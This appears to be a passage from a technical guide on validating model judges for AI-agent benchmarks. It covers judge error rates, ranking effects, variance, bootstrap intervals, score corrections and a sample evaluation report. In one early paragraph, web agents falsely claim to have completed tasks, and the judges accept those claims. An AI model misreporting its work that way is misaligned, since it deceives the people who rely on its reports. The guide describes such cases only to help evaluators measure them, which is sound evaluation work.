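| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge added 19 points to Qwen's score and 5 to 9 points to the others'. As a result, it ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, whereas people put GPT-4o nine points ahead. Self-preference can't explain this, because the judge was GPT-4o. The rules made the same ranking error for a different reason: they rejected many more of GPT-4o's successes than Qwen's. These percentages are consistent with about 78 tasks per agent, so the nine-point lead is only seven tasks.

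Many of the judge's false passes came from accepting the agent's claims. In one case, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the wrong product but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent stopped after putting the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

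Lù and colleagues also asked whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported such an action, it was right only about 7% of the time. An evaluator who asks a judge several questions has to validate its answers to each one.

Judges have improved since then. In the mobile study, nine graduate students labeled 931 attempts by four phone agents, with two to four people on each attempt. Wang and colleagues then tested six judging methods, each with five models. The 30 resulting judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of the attempts. A simple prompt with up to 48 screenshots matched or beat most of the elaborate methods. When the researchers left out the two weakest methods, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

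Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a judge inflates or deflates the score. For the 205 attempts on one benchmark, AndroidWorld, the published rates fit 78 real successes, or 38.0%. The last column of this table is a calculation from those rates:

| Scorer | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's own program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 33.7% |
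| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 44.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL are equally accurate as judges, but the success rates based on their judgments are nearly 14 points apart because GPT-5.2 errs mostly by rejecting real successes and Qwen2.5-VL errs mostly by accepting failures.

Precision also did not predict which of the 30 judges would rank agents correctly, with a correlation of 0.00. A judge can have high precision by passing only the most obvious successes. The correlation was 0.89 for accuracy and 0.90 for F1, which combines precision and recall in one number. Wang and colleagues measured the judges' quality and their rankings on the same attempts, so the true correlations may be lower.

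They report that the choice of judge moved rankings by up to 13 places. This probably overstates the effect on a normal leaderboard. The ranking has 24 entries, each combining one agent with one benchmark. An entry has about 39 attempts on average, so a few changed verdicts can move it many places. A normal leaderboard also wouldn't rank an agent on one benchmark against another agent on a different one.

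### Long tasks and narrow questions

OSWorld-Pro shows how much the judge's accuracy depends on the question. Its tasks have about nine subgoals each, and most subgoals depend on earlier ones. The judge reads the whole trajectory, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, and answers four questions about each step. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of F1 for "yes" answers and F1 for "no" answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

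| Question about a step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal feasible here? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognizing a completed subgoal, but much worse at recognizing an infeasible one, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. People labeled 15.3% of cases infeasible, and a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46, so this judge's 61.9 is modest. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is more subjective, because an option may be hidden in an unopened menu. But people still agreed on it fairly well.

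More reasoning didn't help with judging whether a request was feasible. GPT-5.6 Sol called 9.7% of cases infeasible with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most. This matters for any evaluation that excuses an agent for giving up on an impossible request, as ToolEval does, because the judge may be good at recognizing finished work but bad at deciding whether giving up was justified.

### Why one benchmark reports 96%

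Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, report a much higher figure. Their judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90 to 0.91. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other almost as often as each disagreed with the human labels. Several differences from the web and phone studies could explain the result:

- **The question.** Each decision concerns one criterion of a rubric, such as whether a report has the required structure. Two experts had already split the criteria into single requirements and given each one explicit pass and fail conditions. The web and phone judges had to decide whether a whole attempt succeeded.
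- **The judge.** GPT-5.5 worked as an agent at a very high reasoning setting. Most of the web judges used GPT-4o or models of similar age.
- **The agent.** All 941 decisions concern the work of Claude Opus 4.8. The judge may be less accurate on agents that fail in other ways.
- **The sample.** The decisions come from only 50 tasks, about 19 per task, so they are not 941 independent tests.

The question probably explains much of this. MKA, the other rubric benchmark, had almost the same agreement and kappa with a different judge. OSWorld-Pro's scores also varied widely between questions, even though the judge and trajectories stayed the same.

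As with MKA, small error rates add up over a whole task. If the disagreements were independent, about half of the tasks would contain at least one. Still, Opus 4.8 met every completion criterion on 52% and 56% of tasks in the two judge runs, close to the 54% by human judgment. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in these totals, so the similar percentages don't show that the judge and the people passed the same tasks.

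### Correct verdicts that never reach the score

Validation should cover the final score as well as the judge's verdicts, because the software between them can fail. The agent in *Catching One in Five* takes orders for a coffee brand. A model judge reads each test conversation, and a separate automatic gate passes or fails it. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that human review had found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 confirmed defects.

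The judge had detected many of the problems, even though these figures make it look very poor. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described a fault in the shopping cart or in how the agent handled the customer's confirmation. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so 113 of the 114 notes went under brand voice. The gate didn't use any of the three scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, so all 220 passed.

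Zhang and colleagues also describe faults that are hard to see in a single reply. For example, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's answer requires remembering the items from earlier in the conversation. The study covers one company's agent and deliberately includes many difficult conversations, so its recall figures may not apply elsewhere.

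A scoring formula can also turn correct verdicts into a wrong result. *AnyTool* reports that GPT-4's evaluations matched people's with a "correlation as high as 96.5%", which could mean either a statistical correlation or the share of verdicts that agreed. But when agents got randomly chosen APIs, ToolBench's formula gave a pass rate of 99.0%, because GPT-4 reasonably labeled nearly every request unsolvable with those APIs and ToolBench counts that label as a pass. Running a few attempts with known outcomes through the whole system, from trajectory to final score, would expose errors in both the verdicts and the formula.

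### Checking pairwise verdicts

The web, phone, food-ordering, computer-use and rubric studies all test verdicts on single attempts, so none directly shows how often a judge picks the right winner from a pair. ToolEval's 80.3% and StableToolBench's 56% are based on pairs, but they measure the judge's agreement with people about which trajectory was better, not its agreement with verified outcomes.

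Verified outcomes show which attempt in a pair is better only when exactly one succeeded, so the evaluator keeps only those pairs, as in the earlier test for favoritism. The judge sees each pair in both orders. Its score is how often it picks the successful attempt, with a tie or a choice that changes with the order counted as half.

Suppose an agent and a reference attempt 300 tasks. Both succeed on 100, both fail on 80, only the agent succeeds on 70, and only the reference succeeds on 50:

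| Which attempt succeeded | Pairs | Judge picks the success | Judge picks the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's | 70 | 63 (90%) | 7 |
| Only the reference's | 50 | 35 (70%) | 15 |

The judge agrees with the human-verified outcome on 98 of 120 pairs (82%), but its errors favor the agent. The agent leads the reference by 20 tasks in the human-verified outcomes, while the judge prefers the agent on 78 pairs and the reference on 42, a lead of 36. Reporting only the 82% would hide this bias.

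The 82% also needs a baseline. Instead of comparing the attempts, the evaluator could have the judge pass or fail each one separately and declare a tie if both get the same verdict. If the judge passes a share R of the successes and a share f of the failures in these pairs, then

share of pairs decided correctly = 1/2 + (R − f)/2,

with a tie counted as half right. This equals the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. It holds even if the judge's errors on the two attempts are related. For GPT-5 mini on AndroidWorld, R is 93.6% and f is about 8.7%, which gives 92%. If a direct comparison gets only 82% on the same pairs, the judge should decide success separately and compare the attempts only when both pass.

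Pairs with exactly one success become scarce when both agents are strong. If the agent and the reference each succeed on 95% of tasks, independently of each other, fewer than one task in ten produces such a pair, so 100 pairs would take more than 1,000 tasks. Running each agent several times on the same tasks produces more pairs, but several pairs from one task provide less information than the same number from different tasks. Adding a much weaker agent also produces more pairs, but its failures may be easier to spot than those of the agents under test.

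An evaluator can also use existing labels. The web and mobile datasets each contain attempts by up to four agents at the same task, already labeled by people. The evaluator can form pairs with exactly one success from these attempts and get a first estimate before paying for labels on their own tasks.

When both attempts succeed, the outcome labels don't show which should win, so people have to compare the two attempts directly, with the same options as the judge, including a tie. Agreement between the judge and people needs a separate figure for these pairs, because a judge that reliably prefers a success to a failure may still be close to random when choosing between two successes. A strong agent's win rate will depend mostly on such choices.

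### When to repeat the check

A new judge needs to be validated again even if the rubric stays the same. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same 50 tasks that GPT-5.5 had judged. The share of tasks on which Opus 4.8 met every completion criterion was 54% according to people, 52% according to GPT-5.5 and 30% according to Sonnet 5.5. The average share of criteria met fell only from 82% with GPT-5.5 to 78% with Sonnet 5.5, so a slightly stricter judge had a large effect on the all-or-nothing score. The three agents tested ranked in the same order under both judges, but the lead of Opus 4.8 over GLM-5.2 shrank from 10 percentage points to 2, which is one task.

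A judge's results carry over to some extent from one set of tasks to another. In the mobile study, Wang and colleagues chose the best of the 30 judges on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth. Depending on which benchmark they left out, the chosen judge ranked between first and ninth, and its accuracy was on average 2.2 points below the best judge's. Published results are therefore a sensible way to choose a judge to try, but the evaluator still has to measure its errors on the actual tasks.

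Most of the effort goes into labeling the attempts, but the evaluator can reuse the labels. After a change to the judge or its prompt, rerunning the judge on the stored attempts takes little human time. A new agent needs new labels because its failures may differ from those already in the set. The evaluator also needs a fresh sample after editing the prompt in response to errors on the stored attempts, because those attempts no longer provide an independent test.

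## Computing, correcting and reporting the score

Adding up the judge's verdicts takes one line of code, but the total needs an uncertainty interval because other tasks or another run would have given a different number. It usually also needs a correction for the judge's errors.

### How much of a win rate is luck

Let v be the win rate as a fraction, from W wins and T ties in N comparisons on N different tasks. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

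standard error = √{[(W + T/4)/N − v²] / N}.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of v. An agent with 100 wins and 100 losses on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, so its interval runs from 43% to 57%. If 50 of the 200 comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, the interval narrows to about 44% to 56%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many tasks.

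The win rates from Guo and colleagues' reruns of GPT-3.5 on 200 ToolBench tasks show what ±7 points means in practice:

| Method | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT | 50.0% (the reference itself) | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| DFSDT | 54.0% | 48.0% | 56.0% |

DFSDT is supposed to be the better method, and it may be, but these five win rates can't establish it. They all lie between 43% and 57%. A single run of each method could have put DFSDT ahead by 56% to 46.5%, or behind by 48% to 53%. On average, DFSDT leads the two ReACT reruns by 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points if the runs are independent.

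The five results also share one reference run. If that run happened to go well, all five win rates are too low, and running the agents again would not reveal it. An evaluator who stores one set of reference outputs can report how often an agent beats those outputs, but needs several reference runs to make a claim about the model that produced them.

### Tasks, runs and judge calls

A win rate varies because the evaluator happened to choose these tasks, because the agent works differently each time, and because the judge may change its verdict on the same pair. With n tasks, R runs of the agent on each and J judge calls on each run, the variance of the win rate is

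V_task/n + V_run/(nR) + V_judge/(nRJ),

where each V is the variance from one source. Suppose V_task is 0.10, V_run is 0.10 and V_judge is 0.05, which add up to the 0.25 of a single win-or-loss verdict near 50%. An evaluator who can afford 1,000 judge calls instead of 200 could spend them in three ways:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Judge calls per run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | ±6.9 points |
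| 200 | 1 | 5 | ±6.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | ±5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | ±3.1 points |

Adding tasks reduces all three kinds of variation, while adding judge calls reduces only the variation between judge calls. When new tasks are expensive, adding runs is usually the next best choice.

An agent's results can vary widely between runs even without a judge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent configurations on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software tasks scored with tests. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model's choices deterministic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists causes of variation besides the model, including tool errors, retry policies, timeouts and ambiguous tasks.

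Averaging over many tasks cancels much of this variation. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average over three runs, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order, and the agents in those pairs had close scores. A single run may therefore be enough to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but not to rank two agents with close scores.

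Averages over few tasks are much less stable. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used four tasks, and 42% of the pairs of agent configuration and task finished in some runs but not in others. It measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between configurations. If that share is r for one run, the average of k runs has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging three runs raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.75.

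### Resampling by task

The simple formula for the standard error fails when each task has several verdicts. In the table above, 200 tasks with five runs each give 1,000 verdicts, and treating them as independent would give ±3.1 points instead of ±5.0. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, avoids this if it resamples whole tasks:

1. Average all the verdicts on each task, over runs, orders and judge calls, to get one number per task.
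2. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and average their numbers.
3. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results and take the middle 95% as the interval.

If some tasks are near-copies of one another, the evaluator should draw the whole group together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of one question. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. With an error of that size, a stated margin of ±7 points should be about ±12 to ±17.

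To compare two agents, the evaluator should subtract their results task by task and resample the differences, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose agent A scores 56% and agent B 50% against the same reference on 200 tasks. Treating the two scores as independent gives the 6-point gap an interval of ±9.8 points. But both agents probably do well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.7, pairing them by task narrows the interval to ±5.4 points, which excludes a gap of zero.

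The more agents are compared, the more likely it is that some gaps will look real by chance. Ten equally good agents make 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two of them would appear to differ. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need results paired by question and a correction for the number of comparisons.

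Developers who control how their models generate text can also make the models use the same randomness. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave the models under comparison the same random seed so that chance would not favor either one. On benchmarks with right answers, this method needed up to 75% fewer samples to support the same conclusions.

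However, sharing a seed can change a win rate even with unlimited data. Suppose agent A's notes are worth 1, 2 or 3 points with equal chance, and agent B's are worth 1.1, 2.1 or 3.1. If the shared seed always pairs A's best note with B's best, middle with middle and worst with worst, B wins every comparison. If the agents draw independently, B wins 67% of comparisons. B's average lead is 0.1 points either way. Anyone reporting a win rate should therefore state whether the agents shared a seed.

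### Correcting pass/fail verdicts

None of these intervals allows for the judge's mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of attempts, the pass rate it reports can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, the judge could in the worst case put one agent 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, so its mistakes alone could produce a gap of up to 20 points.

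The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical screening, removes the average error when the evaluator knows two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge passes, which the last section called recall. Specificity is the share of real failures that the judge fails, or 1 minus the false-pass rate. The judge passes some successes and some failures, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

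Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.83, about that of the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench, and passes 40% of an agent's attempts. If its specificity is 0.85, the agent's true success rate is 0.25/0.68, or 37%. If its specificity is 0.75, the true rate is 0.15/0.58, or 26%. Two agents that both score 40% can therefore differ by 11 points in true success rate, if one agent's failed attempts are more convincing and so pass more often.

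The correction therefore needs separate error rates for each agent. In the last section's invented example, the judge passed 69% of agent A's attempts and 71% of agent B's, with a specificity of 0.80 for A and 0.48 for B. Putting each agent's own rates into the formula recovers their true success rates, 70% and 50%. Using the pooled specificity of 0.60 for both gives 58% and 62%, which wrongly keeps B ahead and widens its lead from 2 to 4 percentage points.

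Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma was really 4.8 points better:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
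| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference (explained below) | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the estimate less accurate, yet its interval still excluded zero. Even the last method overstated Gemma's lead, mainly because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

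J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1/J. A one-point error becomes 1.5 points when J is 0.68 and 11 points when it is 0.09. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the J values and its interval. A difference near zero doesn't guarantee that one correction will work for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models' J values could plausibly have been equal, but the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9.

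The corrected rate also needs a wider interval, since the evaluator only estimates sensitivity and specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where p is the observed rate over n attempts, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity from m₁ labeled successes, and q₀ is specificity from m₀ labeled failures. (They also make small adjustments for small samples.)

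Suppose the agent with an observed 40% has 200 judged attempts, and there are 100 labeled successes and 100 labeled failures, the minimum suggested earlier. With a specificity of 0.85, the corrected score of 37% has an interval of about ±12.6 points, compared with an apparent ±6.8 for the raw 40%. Judging an unlimited number of attempts would narrow the corrected interval only to ±7.6, because the uncertainty from the small number of labels would remain.

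If people had used the 200 labels to score random attempts by this agent, without the judge, the interval would have been narrower, at ±6.7. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the corrected score to have a narrower interval than the same number of human labels would give alone. That threshold is for a 50% success rate, the most favorable case for the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini met the threshold on the easier AlpacaEval data.

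The correction is more useful when the evaluator can reuse old labels. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if the new agent succeeds more or less often than the labeled ones did, provided that the judge's error rates are the same. Fiedler's results suggest that these rates may differ. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives a version of the correction that lets the error rates differ between kinds of output.

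The formula can also give impossible answers. With a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.85, it corrects an observed pass rate of 10% to −7%. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but a strongly negative one means that the judge's error rates on these attempts differ from those in the labeled sample.

The formula cannot usefully correct the score from a judge that never reports a problem. When the gate in Zhang and colleagues' food-ordering study flagged nothing, the formula gave a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the gate's sensitivity. If such a gate had flagged 10% of conversations and caught a fifth of real defects, the true defect rate would be 50% if it raised no false alarms and 33% if it wrongly flagged 5% of defect-free conversations. Zhang and colleagues treat such figures only as rough illustrations because nobody had measured the gate's false-alarm rate.

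Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent may only need to know whether it fails too often. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the maximum acceptable failure rate to the rate the judge would report, instead of correcting the score. Suppose the maximum is 10%, and the judge flags 85% of failures and 17% of successes. An agent exactly at the maximum would have a judged failure rate of 17% + (85% − 17%) × 0.10, or 23.8%. To pass, an agent's judged failure rate has to be far enough below 23.8% to rule out chance, including chance errors in the 85% and 17% estimates.

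### Correcting a win rate

Prediction-powered inference suits win rates better because it needs no separate error rates for successes and failures. The judge compares every pair, people compare a random sample of the same pairs, and the evaluator calculates

corrected win rate = judge's average on all pairs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample,

with a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose the judge gives the agent 62% over 1,000 pairs. On a sample of 100, the judge gives it 63% and people give it 55%. The judge was 8 points too generous on the sample, so the corrected win rate is 54%.

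The human labels determine what the corrected score means. If people say which attempt they prefer, it estimates how often people would prefer the agent. If they instead verify outcomes, the evaluator can record 1 when only the agent succeeded, 0 when only the reference did and 0.5 otherwise. The corrected score then estimates the score from a perfect judge, 50% + (p − q)/2, where p and q are the success rates of the agent and the reference. The verified outcomes also give p and q separately.

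A poor judge adds noise, so it is better to give its verdicts less weight:

corrected win rate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses this method for win rates. It sets λ to the covariance of the human and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, both computed on the sample. If λ is 0.6 in the example, the result is 55% + 0.6 × (62% − 63%), or 54.4%.

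The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. With the best λ and many more judged pairs than labels, each human label does the work of

1/(1 − ρ²) labels.

If there are no ties, and both people and the judge pick the agent half the time, ρ is twice the agreement minus 1. At 80% agreement, ρ is 0.6, so 100 human labels do the work of 100/0.64, or about 156. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports lower agreement, 68.34%, between a model and people on 39,716 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The table applies the same assumptions to that figure and to some earlier ones:

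| Agreement with people | Judge | 100 labels, best λ | 100 labels, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | GPT-3.5 Turbo in StableToolBench | 101 | 57 |
| 66% | GDPval's automated grader | 111 | 74 |
| 68% | A model on Chatbot Arena votes | 116 | 79 |
| 78% | GPT-4 Turbo in StableToolBench | 146 | 114 |
| 80% | Hypothetical | 156 | 125 |
| 90% | Hypothetical | 278 | 250 |

Below 75% agreement, the unweighted formula is worse than ignoring the judge. Measured savings are also modest. Zhou and colleagues needed up to 12.2% fewer human labels with an off-the-shelf judge and up to 24.8% fewer after training the judge on human votes. At those maximum savings, 100 human labels used with the judge are worth about 114 and 133 labels used alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which requires about 82% agreement under the same assumptions.

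The gain also shrinks when there are few unlabeled pairs, as is common in agent evaluations. If people label 100 of 200 pairs, 80% agreement makes those labels worth about 122, not 156.

A judge can agree with people often just because most attempts get the same verdict, and that kind of agreement does not reduce the number of human labels needed. If an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks and a judge passes 95% of its attempts at random, the judge agrees with people about 90% of the time, but the correlation ρ between their verdicts is zero.

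### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed when these conditions hold:

- The human labels and the judge's verdicts are both binary.
- The labeled cases are a random sample.
- The correction is unbiased, and uses nothing about a task beyond its label and verdict.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds.

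The last condition applies to a new agent that is better at its task than the judge is at judging it. If the agent fails on 10 tasks in 100 and the judge is wrong on at least 10 in 100, the judge makes at least as many errors as the agent has failures. Its verdicts then give little information about which attempts failed, and ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

This limit applies more naturally to success rates than to win rates. The proof doesn't cover an agent with a 50% win rate and a judge with 80% agreement, because they don't meet the last condition. The general formula still applies, and under it a judge with balanced verdicts needs more than 85% agreement to save over half the labels. On the MT-Bench chat data, GPT-4 nearly doubled the value of the labels for some models but didn't fully double it for any.

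An evaluator can exceed the limit when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the maximum gain rises from two to four. A validated reference answer, or a rubric an expert has already prepared, could make judging agents easy enough to exceed the limit. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no also helped in Dorner and colleagues' tests, although the gain stayed below two for the strongest models.

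### Choosing a correction

The choice of correction method depends mainly on where the human labels come from. If people can label a random sample of the agent's own attempts, weighted prediction-powered inference is safer, because it gives a useless judge a weight λ near zero and the estimate then relies almost entirely on the human labels. Fiedler found it the most reliable of the methods tested, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more efficient than Rogan–Gladen. If the only labels come from other agents, Rogan–Gladen is the method to use, and the evaluator should state its assumption that the judge's error rates are the same for all the agents.

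Neither method in its basic form suits a leaderboard such as GDPval-AA, which chooses new comparisons based on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to this case.

### A model report

Readers can check a corrected score only if the report says how the evaluator produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Several of its items apply to any evaluation that uses a judge. A report should name the grading model and any changes made to it, describe the grading process, and say whether anyone compared the grader with people or other automatic graders. If people did the grading, the report should describe them and state how often they agreed. It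 should also give the exact version of the tested model, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

A report on a pairwise evaluation also needs to state the order of the outputs and how ties were treated, but STREAM's summary checklist has no items for either. Fiedler adds that a report should state whether the score is corrected, whether the correction uses labels from the same model, and which sources of random variation the interval covers.

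Here is a report of an invented evaluation. A developer wants to know whether release 2.1 of a booking agent is better than release 1.8:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | How often people would prefer the new release's attempt to the stored attempt by the old one |
| Tasks | 400 requests to book a hotel and send a note to a group, in a test copy of the booking system |
| Agent | Release 2.1, default settings, three runs per task |
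| Reference output | Release 1.8, one stored run per task from November 2, 2026 |
| Direct checks | A program checks both bookings and the facts in both notes; an attempt that passes beats one that fails |
| Judge | Exact model release and reasoning setting; from a different family than the agent's model; reads both trajectories and both notes |
| Prompt | Version 4, printed in full, fixed before the human check |
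| Order | Both orders; conflicting verdicts, on 13% of pairs, count as ties |
| Ties | Half a win, including double failures |
| Raw result | 49% wins, 24% ties, 27% losses; win rate 61.0%, 95% interval 57.5% to 64.5%, from resampling tasks |
| Human check | One run from each of 200 random tasks; two people per pair, without the judge's verdict; 84% agreement before discussion |
| Win rate on the checked pairs | Judge 62.0%, people 55.0% |
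| Judge's errors on the new release | Passed 112 of 124 successes and 15 of 76 failures |
| Judge's errors on the old release | Passed 101 of 112 successes and 8 of 88 failures |
| Corrected win rate | 55.0% + 0.6 × (61.0% − 62.0%) = 54.4%, 95% interval 49% to 59%, covering tasks, runs and human labels |
| Verified outcomes | Both succeeded on 90 tasks, only the new release on 34, only the old release on 22, neither on 54 |
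| Verified success rates | New release 62%, old release 56%; difference 6 points, 95% interval −1 to 13 |

To get the interval for the corrected win rate, the developer resamples tasks and repeats the whole correction each time, including the calculation of λ.

The interval around the corrected win rate includes 50%, so the developer can't claim that the new release is clearly better, although the raw win rate would have supported that claim. The judge passed 20% of the new release's failures but only 9% of the old one's, which may explain part of the 7-point gap between the judge and people. The developer can report that the new release succeeded on 62% of the checked tasks and may be slightly better than the old one. To settle whether it is better, the developer would need more human labels, because another thousand judge calls on the same 400 tasks would barely narrow the corrected interval.
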